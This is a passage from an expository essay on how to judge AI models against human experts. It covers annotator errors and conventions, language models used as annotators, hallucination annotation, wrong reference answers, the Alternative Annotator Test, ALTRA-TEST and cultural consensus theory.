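Here β is the error due to the item's difficulty, ρ is the annotator's lasting tendency, and σ is a slip on that occasion. An annotator who knows little medicine and rejects the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures will probably reject it again next month. A distracted annotator who denies that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth will probably get it right next time. Asking the same annotator again therefore exposes the error about Venus but not the one about vitamin D, unless another annotator's explanation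 supplies the missing knowledge.

This formula also treats a convention as a lasting tendency, so it cannot distinguish one from a lasting mistake. An annotator who learned to label national sports teams as locations, for example, will do so every time. Chew and colleagues therefore add a version in which the true label can differ between annotators, and a way to assess which version suits a task better. When they applied their framework to the data from Weber-Genzel and colleagues, they found evidence of item difficulty, lasting tendencies and momentary slips. Such an analysis can show that annotators differ systematically, but it cannot by itself show whether they follow a different convention or share a misunderstanding.

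The "neutral" labels show how much a rule based on withdrawal may miss. The writers, their peers or both rejected 153 explanations for "neutral". In 92 of these cases, only the peers objected and the writer stood by the explanation. Some of the 92 may be lasting mistakes and others valid minority readings, but the votes do not show how many are of each kind.

The rule is also more likely to miss a mistake that several people made, because everyone who used a label has to withdraw it. If each person has an independent 60% chance of recognising the mistake, the rule catches it 60% of the time when one person made it, but only 22% of the time (0.6³) when three people did.

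Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested how well different methods could find the withdrawn labels. They scored each method by average precision, which is 100 for a method that ranks all the withdrawn labels first and about 14.7 for random ranking. Counting approvals from the other three annotators scored 46.5. Counting how many of 100 crowd workers had chosen each label scored 32.5, and GPT-4, since superseded, scored 31.3 by rating the explanations. The best method that learned from the labels alone scored 22.8.

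They take this as a sign that a few trained annotators are more useful than a large crowd. But the comparison favours the trained annotators, because the same four people also decided which labels were errors. A label that all four chose could count as an error only if all four withdrew it, so the number of annotators who chose a label was bound to be a good predictor of whether it counted as an error.

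All of this concerns everyday English. Anyone who reads well can judge whether "as low as 5 cents" rules out $5, whereas judging a diagnosis code requires both medical knowledge and coding rules. Weber-Genzel and colleagues expect their procedure to work for other tasks but did not try any. Explanations might be even more useful in a specialist field, because an annotator can use them to name a convention. An English musician who reads "H7, because German charts write H for B" learns why the label looks odd and can check the explanation. But a judge who has never heard of a coding rule may reject a correct explanation that relies on it.

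### Replacing the annotators with language models

Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. Together they spent 164 hours, or 20 minutes per item. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) tried to save this time by having language models do both rounds on the same 500 items. They used two Llama models and two Qwen models, all of which now have successors.

A model first wrote every distinct explanation it could find for each label, and could write none if the label made no sense. It then scored each explanation from 0 to 1 on how well it supported the label. If all the explanations for a label scored below a threshold, the label counted as an error.

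The models rarely declined to explain a label. Three of the four gave reasons for all three labels on nearly every item, while the human annotators used an average of 1.76 labels per item. The models also scored explanations leniently when they saw one at a time, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.85. Most were stricter when they saw competing explanations together.

This worked poorly for finding the labels that people had withdrawn. The best combination of model and prompt had an average precision of 26.8, and several did no better than chance. Human self-review works because people sometimes notice their own slips. A model that can generate arguments for any label has less basis for rejecting the ones it produces.

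Zuo and colleagues got a more favourable result when they used the cleaned labels to train two small classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, to predict how 100 crowd workers had divided their labels on other items. Removing the labels that the human annotators had withdrawn reduced the F1 score from 0.58 to 0.55 for BERT and from 0.62 to 0.61 for RoBERTa. Removing the labels that a language model had rejected raised the F1 score slightly in every case, to as much as 0.64 for BERT and 0.68 for RoBERTa.

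This does not show that the language models found more real errors. The classifiers had to match a crowd's labels, and crowds make mistakes too. If many crowd workers read the newspaper item loosely and chose "contradiction", deleting that label would make a classifier's predictions match the crowd less closely, even if the deletion was correct.

The study's other measure, KL divergence, has a further weakness. It is the same gap between two distributions that Tomov and colleagues used for epistemic uncertainty, and lower is better. BERT scored 0.170 when trained on the original human labels and 0.118 when trained on the unfiltered output of a model that had justified all three labels, although that output only presented every label as equally valid in every case. A measure that gives such uninformative training data a better score than human labels is a poor guide to which labels are errors.

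### How reliably people recognise an invention

Evaluators of generative models often ask experts to mark the exact part of an output that a model invented, which is harder than deciding whether someone else's label makes sense. Restoration models turn a poor image, such as a brain scan from a cheap low-field machine, into a sharper one, and may add structures that were never there. In *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025), two experts marked invented regions patch by patch in 50 restored images, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.30.

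Kim and colleagues do not say how many patches each expert marked. If each had marked 10%, a kappa of 0.30 would mean that the second expert had marked only about 37% of the patches the first considered invented. Part of the disagreement could be about where an invention ends, since placing a boundary one patch apart also lowers kappa.

Automatic scores could not replace human judgement. In examples from industrial inspection and brain scans, three standard measures of image quality gave higher scores to sharp images with invented detail than to slightly blurred but correct ones. These measures, like the character error rate, can score a plausible error better than a harmless difference.

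The researchers solved this by planting inventions where they already knew the right answer. From 1,450 slices of brain scans, they generated images with false structures in chosen places. Some of these structures conflict with the original measurement. A computer can detect them by degrading the restored image in the same way as the original scan and checking the result against what the scanner recorded. Other structures fit the measurement but are still wrong, and detecting them requires the true image or knowledge of anatomy. Choosing Stephanus for "S. Parisiensis" is a similar problem, because the name fits everything on the page.

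Two experts who saw the altered images mixed with ordinary restorations identified them correctly only 50.5% of the time. Kim and colleagues report this as evidence that the planted inventions look realistic. The result also suggests that an expert without the original image may be unable to find an invention. Planted examples avoid this problem, but they may differ from the mistakes that models make on their own.

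Annotators also disagree about which parts of a text are invented. Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, analysed a dataset in which three people marked the hallucinated parts of models' descriptions of images in four languages. Depending on the language, 80% to 86% of the marked characters had been marked by only one of the three.

The instructions explain some of this disagreement. They defined a hallucination as content that contradicts the image or that the image does not support, but did not say how to treat facts that a viewer could not easily verify. Some models correctly named the place where a photograph was taken, and annotators marked the name as a hallucination because no sign in the picture showed it. Under a definition that also allows support from established knowledge, the name would not be a hallucination, though an annotator would need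 to know the place to recognize that.

How much annotators disagree depends on what they have to decide. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes*, studied how three models, including GPT-5, repaired 832 faults in Java programs. Besides a repair, the models had to produce evidence that they understood the fault, such as a list of the lines that would run or a new test that would expose it. Two of the researchers independently examined 812 sampled cases and classified what went wrong. Their initial agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for faulty repairs and 0.49 for faulty understanding.

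The lower figure reflects disagreement about what kind of mistake the model had made and what had probably caused it. Software had largely settled whether the model was wrong by recording which lines ran and whether each new test worked. For repairs, the researchers could compare the model's code with the developer's own solution and with failing tests, which may have made classification easier.

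The annotators resolved their differences in meetings with two more experienced colleagues and recorded a label only once everyone agreed. Such meetings can correct careless labels, but the final dataset doesn't show which cases were hard. In the natural language inference study, annotators judged separately and their votes remain visible, so readers can see that the four annotators split evenly over the newspaper price.

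### When the reference is wrong

The expert who made the reference annotation may also be wrong. In *Deep aerenchyma*, Atef, Fierro-Dominguez and colleagues (2026) checked this for a model that measures air spaces, which form when cells die, in cross-sections of rice roots. In the microscope images, living cells and air spaces both look like holes with bright walls, so annotators rely on signs such as wavy or broken walls to tell them apart. The annotators shared a guide with worked examples, but it did not settle every case, especially in young roots.

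The model's estimates of the share of tissue that was air space closely matched the annotators' on 236 test images. To study the exceptions, the researchers picked 23 images at random from those with the largest disagreements. Two senior rice biologists who had not made the original annotations then attributed each mismatch to the annotator or the model, or left it undecided.

| Reviewer | Annotator errors | Model errors | Undecidable | Total |
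|---|---|---|---|---|
| First biologist | 70 | 59 | 3 | 132 |
| Second biologist | 54 | 53 | 13 | 120 |
| Sum | 124 | 112 | 16 | 252 |

Atef and colleagues emphasise that there were 11% more annotator errors than model errors. Nearly all of that difference comes from the first biologist, since the second found almost equal numbers of each. The totals also count the two reviewers' verdicts as separate errors, although both may have been judging the same mismatch. The paper does not report how often they agreed.

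The size of the errors may matter more than their number. According to the reviewers, annotators tended to misplace large regions, which considerably changed the measured share of air space, while the model mostly drew boundaries slightly wrong. This supports the conclusion that many of the worst mismatches did not come from model errors. However, both reviewers co-wrote the paper, and its description of the review gives no indication that the researchers hid which outline came from the model. The figures also exclude errors that the model shares with its annotators, because those produce no mismatch to review.

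It is easier to show that a reference answer is wrong when someone can redo the work. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists, with answers that an AI agent could not plausibly guess. At first, the best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, seemed to get several wrong. The researchers then consulted the specialists and found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

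The physicists who had written the wrong answers retracted them, as happened with the withdrawn labels in natural language inference. The physicists had much better grounds for doing so, because they could repeat a calculation step by step, and two separate derivations are unlikely to produce the same long number by accident. A biologist who looks again at a blurred root has only the same image to go on.

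The physics problems also contained differences in convention. Chandra and colleagues had tried to avoid them by asking for numbers, since physicists can write the same formula in many ways. After the final runs, an automated check of the answers still found two prompts that did not fully specify a convention. The answer key now accepts the conventions that the tested agents chose. Anyone who reuses the problems has to watch for this, because an agent that chooses another legitimate convention could still lose the point.

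### Involving experts from the start

The key would not have needed the change if specialists had checked the two physics prompts for missing conventions beforehand. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) argue in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* that experts should take part from the start of a benchmark, which they say they learned "the hard way".

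The research team prepared 64 questions about elections and medicine. A political consultant who co-wrote the paper helped write the election questions and answered them. For medicine, the team wrote the questions from public sources and brought in a physician to answer them. An automatic grader then scored the experts' answers and those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early chatbot model, for signs of hallucination.

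The physician's answers scored considerably worse than the chatbot's. They contained more factual claims (14.9 against 5.0 on the grader's scale) and no references to supporting evidence (0 against 1.8). They also contained more speculation, because a doctor usually considers several possible diagnoses and orders tests to narrow them down. When the researchers asked why there were no sources, the physician explained that doctors do not cite them to patients, and when pressed to name one, he answered "med school".

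The grader had mistaken a professional convention for a sign that the answer was invented. A benchmark built on such scores would reward a chatbot for adding citations and penalise it for talking like a doctor. An expert who helped choose the scores could have pointed this out before anyone collected answers.

The case study is weak evidence for the general claim. It involved one expert in each field, and the fields differ in many ways besides when the expert joined. Election law usually gives a single correct answer, and political professionals are used to citing it. The poor medical scores clearly show that the grader was unsuitable, but they are much weaker evidence that involving the physician earlier would have prevented the problem. Until someone asked about the missing sources, the physician might not have thought to mention a habit that every doctor shares.

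The obvious objection is cost. Norman and colleagues acknowledge that medical, legal and scientific consultants often charge several hundred dollars an hour and that expertise in one field rarely transfers even to a neighbouring one. If specialists charged $300 an hour and took the same 164 hours as the annotators of the 500 inference items, their work would cost $49,200, or about $98 per item.

Norman and colleagues reply that this costs little compared with training a model, and that many teams can reuse the same expert answers for years, until the science or the law changes. The argument is convincing for a large developer or a shared public benchmark. It is less convincing for an archive that wants to check one collection of letters, because nobody else may need the answers.

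Even on a small budget, such an archive can consult an expert for an hour before the work starts, which may be enough to list the conventions in use and decide which the grader should accept. That prevents the same harmless mismatch from appearing hundreds of times later. The archive can then spend most of the paid time on mismatches that remain after converting both texts to one convention, and on a random sample of matches to catch errors that the model and the reference share.

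### Blind review with an "undecidable" option

The rice study shows how an evaluator might improve the review of mismatches. A reviewer who knows which outline a colleague drew may defend it, and one who helped build the model may favour the model's. To prevent this, the evaluator can show the two versions in random order without saying where they came from. Reviewers may still recognise a model by its unusually smooth outlines or its spelling habits, so it is worth checking whether the review was really blind by asking them afterwards to guess the source.

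Letting reviewers mark cases "undecidable" keeps guesses out of the totals. Suppose that 100 mismatches include 36 clear annotator errors, 24 clear model errors and 40 cases that the evidence cannot settle. A reviewer who can leave cases open will report those same numbers. A reviewer who must choose, and blames the model in 30 of the 40 unclear cases, will report 46 annotator errors and 54 model errors. The forced choice reverses which kind of error appears more common, even though the reviewer judged every clear case correctly.

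Allowing experts to leave cases undecided creates a difficulty, because they use the option differently. The second rice biologist left 13 of 120 mismatches undecided, and the first left 3 of 132. The second may have been more cautious, or the first more perceptive. Having both judge the same cases independently and publishing their individual verdicts would help show which.

When work involves conventions, reviewers also need to be able to mark both versions as acceptable. The biologists could only blame the annotator, blame the model or leave the mismatch undecided, so they had no correct label for two legitimate ways of outlining the same air space. "Both acceptable" means that the reviewer sees two valid answers, while "undecidable" means that the evidence does not show which answer is right. A musician would mark Δ and "maj7" as both acceptable, and an editor would mark Stephanus and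 Severinus as undecidable.

A reviewer who accepts both versions should be required to name the convention behind each and who uses it. Otherwise, reviewers can easily choose "both acceptable" to avoid a hard decision. If a case can't be decided, the reviewer should note what would settle it, such as a sharper image or another charter that names the same person. If nothing could settle it, the evaluator should leave the item out of the accuracy score. A model that states one of the two names as fact has still invented it.

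## Does the model behave like one more expert?

Having experts review every mismatch is expensive, and some cases remain undecidable. Evaluators can also use labels they may already have to compare how often a model disagrees with the experts to how often the experts disagree with one another. The four professional musicians in the study by Koops and colleagues gave the same chord root 76% of the time on average. A model that matched them 75% of the time would agree with them about as often as they agree with one another, while one that matched them 40% of the time would agree far less often. To use this comparison as a test, evaluators have to decide how close the two rates must be and how many items they need to be sure.

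### Leaving out one expert at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether a language model can replace human annotators. It requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators whose label the model matches, and the share whose label the left-out annotator matches.
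3. Count how often the model does at least as well as the left-out annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's rate is higher than the annotator's rate minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the model is.
5. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if its winning rate, the share of annotators it beats, is at least 0.5.

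Suppose three musicians label a moment Gmaj7, Gmaj7 and G, and the model answers Gmaj7. If we leave out the third musician, the model matches both remaining labels and the third musician matches neither, so the model wins. If we leave out the first musician, the remaining labels are Gmaj7 and G. The model and the first musician each match one, so they tie.

The allowance, ε, has a large effect on the result. Suppose that, against one annotator, a model wins on 15 items, ties on 65 and loses on 20. The model's rate is 0.80 and the annotator's is 0.85. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, who are expensive and usually reliable, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model beats this annotator with an ε of 0.2 (p ≈ 0.007) but not with 0.1 (p ≈ 0.2). When Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four models, all four failed on almost every dataset when ε was below 0.05 and passed on almost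 every one when it was above 0.3.

The correction in the last step is needed because a model compared with several annotators has several chances to win by luck. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which lowers the required p-value. If the model beats only one of three annotators, for example, that win needs a p-value below about 0.009 instead of the usual 0.05.

The test was tried on ten datasets with six models, all since superseded. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt. Results also varied within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, every model that could read images passed on features of colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. An evaluator should therefore test each kind of label separately.

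A model can pass the test without any expertise if one label is very common. In a dataset of ratings for machine-written summaries, experts gave the top mark for consistency 89% of the time, so a program that always gave the top mark would pass. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rarer labels more weight.

Ties can also hide inventions. An invented label matches nobody's and scores zero, but if the left-out expert's label matches nobody's either, the result is a tie. If three editors expand the "S." in "S. Parisiensis" in three different ways and a model makes up a fourth name, the model ties with all three. In simulations with unreliable annotators, Calderon and colleagues found that the test became easier to pass as the number of possible labels grew, because such ties became more common. They recommend using a smaller ε in these cases and reporting how often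 the model matches the majority. Chord labelling could also be affected, since Koops and colleagues' four musicians used 290 different labels.

### Replacing one label on each item

The Alternative Annotator Test works only if the same people label many of the same items, but large projects often divide the work among hundreds of people. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that requires at least three labels per item but no record of who gave them.

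A program draws a random sample of items, picks three human labels for each, and calculates how well they agree, using Krippendorff's alpha to correct for chance. It then replaces one of the three labels on each item with the model's label and calculates agreement again. It repeats this with new samples, 300 times in the experiments on real data. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions,

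agreement with the model + 0.1 × (1 − human agreement) > human agreement

The test allows a larger drop in agreement where people disagree more. If human agreement is 0.6, the allowance is 0.04, so agreement may fall to 0.56. If human agreement is 0.2, the allowance is 0.08.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When the models reasoned step by step, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed (35%). With the best prompt style for each combination, 95 passed (47%), though this figure is somewhat generous because several attempts give a model more chances to pass by luck. Results varied widely by task. With step-by-step reasoning, all 11 text models passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, but none passed on rating the intensity of loneliness in texts. Agreement among the loneliness annotators was 0.90, and replacing one of their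 labels with a model's lowered it to 0.61 at best.

One dataset, in which people sorted images into ten categories, also had independent correct answers. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on it. Nine were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and eight of those passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test can detect errors when each item has one right answer, but such a task leaves little room for differences in convention.

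In simulations where people barely agreed (agreement below 0.05), a model that labelled at random passed the test 62% to 92% of the time. It never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, and find that about 100 items are often enough.

### Recovering an answer key from agreement

Both tests treat the experts as a single group. Anthropologists have a method that can also reveal when this is a mistake. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) considers a researcher who interviews people about their culture without knowing the right answers or how much each person knows. Its model, now known as cultural consensus theory, estimates both from the answers alone. The University of Manchester's *cultural consensus analysis* compares this to recovering a test's lost answer key from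 the test-takers' answers.

In the simplest version, each person knows an answer with probability D, called their competence, and otherwise guesses. After a correction for lucky guesses, the expected agreement between two people is the product of their competences. Suppose the corrected agreement is 0.72 between Anna and Ben, 0.63 between Anna and Carl, and 0.56 between Ben and Carl. Then

Anna's competence = √(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.9

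Ben's must be 0.72/0.9 = 0.8 and Carl's 0.63/0.9 = 0.7. Nobody needed to know a single correct answer.

The model then estimates the answer key, giving more weight to the answers of more competent people. On a true-or-false question, someone with a competence of 0.9 is right 95% of the time, because when they don't know the answer, they guess correctly half the time. Someone with a competence of 0.2 is right 60% of the time. If one person with a competence of 0.9 answers "true" and two people with a competence of 0.2 answer "false", the odds are about 8 to 1 in favour of "true". *Culture as Consensus* reports that the model gives good results with as few as four people in familiar subjects.

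*Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* lists three assumptions behind the method: there is one common truth, people who don't know an answer make one up independently, and all the questions concern the same topic. Specialists who follow different conventions break the first assumption.

### Six experts and two keys

Suppose six musicians label ten chords, and all six hear every chord correctly. Three use German note names and three use English ones. Eight of the chords have B or B flat as their root, which the two groups write differently. Musicians in the same group therefore agree on every label, while musicians in different groups agree on only 2 of the 10, or 20%.

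| | Each German-style musician | Each English-style musician |
|---|---|---|
| German-style musician | 1 | 0.2 |
| English-style musician | 0.2 | 1 |

Written out for all six musicians, this becomes a six-by-six agreement matrix. (It is simplified, since a full analysis would correct for chance.) The matrix has six eigenvalues, numbers that show how much of the agreement each of several independent patterns accounts for. Here they add up to 6. The largest belongs to the pattern that all six musicians share, and the second to the contrast between the groups:

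shared pattern: 3 × 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 3.6

contrast between groups: 3 × 1 − 3 × 0.2 = 2.4

The other four eigenvalues are zero. If all six musicians instead followed one key with occasional slips, so that every pair agreed 90% of the time, the largest eigenvalue would be 1 + 5 × 0.9 = 5.5 and the other five would each be 0.1.

A common rule of thumb is that a researcher should assume a single key only if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second. The ratio is 1.5 for the two groups of musicians and 55 for the single group. Real groups with one key usually fall between these values. In *Comprehending Adverbs of Doubt and Certainty in Health Communication*, the first two eigenvalues were 3.69 and 0.48, a ratio of nearly 8. Another warning sign is a negative competence score, which means a person tends to answer against the shared key. *Physician professionalism* treats such scores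 as evidence of more than one subgroup.

Later versions of the theory allow several keys. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) describes one in which each person follows exactly one key. A person's judgement of an item is the key's value for that item plus a random error, whose typical size is the item's difficulty divided by the person's competence. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2024) used a version that estimates the number of keys from the data. Among 2,105 American adults who answered 62 questions about artificial intelligence, it found four groups, with 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 members.

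A model added to the six musicians might follow the German key, choose a key at random for each chord, or invent every label.

| Model's behaviour | Matches at least one expert | Matches the German key | Matches the English key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the German key | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Chooses a key at random for each chord | 100% | about 60% | about 60% |
| Invents every label | 0% | 0% | 0% |

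The second model mixes conventions, so no musician could rely on its chart. Every chord it gives matches at least one of the answer keys. On the eight disputed chords it matches each key about half the time, which gives it a score of about (2 + 4)/10 = 60% against either key.

The Alternative Annotator Test would nevertheless give it a perfect score. When the test leaves out a German-style musician, two German-style and three English-style musicians remain. On a disputed chord, the left-out musician matches two of the five. The model matches two if it gives the German label and three if it gives the English one, so it always does at least as well as the musician. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model under this scoring gives the majority's label and breaks ties at random. The experts here are split three to three, so the mixing model's random choice of label is optimal.

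AltRA-Test would not detect the mixing either. Two different musicians agree on 52% of the chords on average, while the model agrees with a musician on 60%. Replacing a musician with the model would therefore tend to raise agreement.

A model that invents many of its labels can still pass when the experts follow two keys. Suppose there are 100 chords in the same proportions, and a model follows the German key except on 35 disputed chords, where it invents a label. Against each English-style musician, it wins on 45 chords, ties on 20 and loses on 35. It wins on those 45 because all three German-style musicians are still in the panel, so its German labels match more people than the English-style musician's labels do. With an ε of 0.2, the model beats all three English-style musicians and loses to all three German-style ones. Its winning rate is therefore 0.5, and it passes although 35% of its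 labels are invented. With an ε of 0.1, this model would fail, but one that invented 30% of its labels would still pass.

The evaluator can avoid these problems by first using the agreement matrix to group the musicians, then testing the model against each group. Within the German-style group, a left-out musician matches the other two on every chord. The model that follows the German key ties every time and passes. The mixing model loses on about 40 of 100 chords and fails, as does the model with 35 inventions. This method requires at least three experts from each tradition, who may be hard to find if the tradition is rare.

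### When the group consists of models

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) also applied cultural consensus theory to language models, using questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. They had ten models answer as if they came from each of ten countries, using six prompts for each model. For each of 12 areas, such as religion and corruption, they estimated one answer key from the human answers and another from the models' answers.

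On corruption, the two keys matched on 80% of questions in countries with several large ethnic groups and on 88% in more uniform ones. The models agreed with one another more than people did, which Pothugunta and Lalor call consensus inflation. On happiness and well-being, the keys matched on only 44% and 36% of questions, and the models agreed with one another less than people did.

The pattern for science and technology is the most troubling for anyone trying to recognise conventions. The keys matched on only 36% and 48% of questions, yet the models again agreed with one another more than people did. An evaluator who saw only the models' answers might conclude that they came from a group with its own convention, although no such group of people may exist.

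Some of the models' agreement may come from the design of the study. The sixty sets of answers came from only ten models, so they are not independent, and five of those models belong to the Qwen family. The competence formula also discards minus signs, so consistently answering against the majority could earn the same score as consistently agreeing with it. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that a high score shows closeness to the majority's answers and should not be taken as better cultural knowledge. Values surveys also differ from specialist labelling, because an opinion about religion cannot be checked against a recording or a manuscript page.

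### Small groups and shared errors

Comparing a model with a pooled panel disadvantages a model that follows a minority convention. Omar and colleagues simulated ten annotators in two groups, each with its own correct answers. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even when it made fewer slips than the human annotators. This disadvantage shrank as the groups approached equal size.

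Omar and colleagues also found signs of it in real data. In a collection of chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, four models passed when the test drew on all the annotators. The researchers then repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only one of the four, Gemma-3-12B, passed in every group, and the other three all failed among Latinx annotators. The failures were narrow, and running 13 tests gives each model more chances to fail one by accident, so this is suggestive evidence at most. Demographic groups are also an imperfect substitute for groups that share a convention. For musicians, grouping by training or notation would make more sense.

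Omar and colleagues offer another version of the test that also fails a model if it makes the labels much more uniform than people do. This version could help an evaluator notice that a model has erased real differences between experts from the labels, but it needs many more items. With 300 items, it passed only 52% of simulated models that made exactly as many errors as the human annotators.

A very small group may be impossible to distinguish from careless annotators. Suppose a seventh musician joins the six and uses a rare regional notation that matches neither key. That musician agrees with nobody, as would a model that invents every label, so the agreement matrix contains the same numbers for both. Omar and colleagues also note that varied labels alone are not enough to distinguish a minority view from noise. A second musician from the same region would make it possible to tell the two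 cases apart, because two people who independently use the same unusual signs are unlikely to be making them up.

Routine data cleaning can remove such people before anyone looks for a pattern. The study of adverbs dropped eight participants whose competence was below 0.30. They may have been inattentive or understood the words differently from everyone else. The study of physicians treated a group as sharing one view if fewer than 5% of its members had negative scores. It needed at least 28 physicians in each group, and a group of that size could meet the threshold with one dissenter (3.6%).

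Agreement also cannot reveal an error that all the experts share. If every transcriber misreads the same worn letter, cultural consensus theory will put the misreading in the answer key and rate them all as highly competent. A model that reads the letter correctly will lose points. When Omar and colleagues simulated human annotators who tended towards the same wrong label while the model did not, 9% of the models that were better than the annotators failed the test. When the model shared the annotators' tendency, every better model passed.

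*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that cultural consensus models generally assume the consensus is correct. The model it proposes also uses people's predictions of how others will answer. These predictions might also help identify conventions, which on Lewis's account depend on what people expect of one another. A German musician who writes H may well predict that English colleagues will write B for the same note, while a transcriber who has misread a letter will probably expect everyone else to read it the same way. Predictions could therefore distinguish some conventions from mistakes, although an expert who knows only one notation would also expect everyone to agree.

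The peer-prediction model can be applied to a single question, whereas cultural consensus models need several questions to estimate anyone's competence. The two annotator tests judge a model by its average performance over a set of items. Suppose a model matches the experts on 95 of 100 names in an archive and invents the other five. It could easily pass, but the result would not show which five names are false, so an archivist who doubts one of them would still have to check the page.
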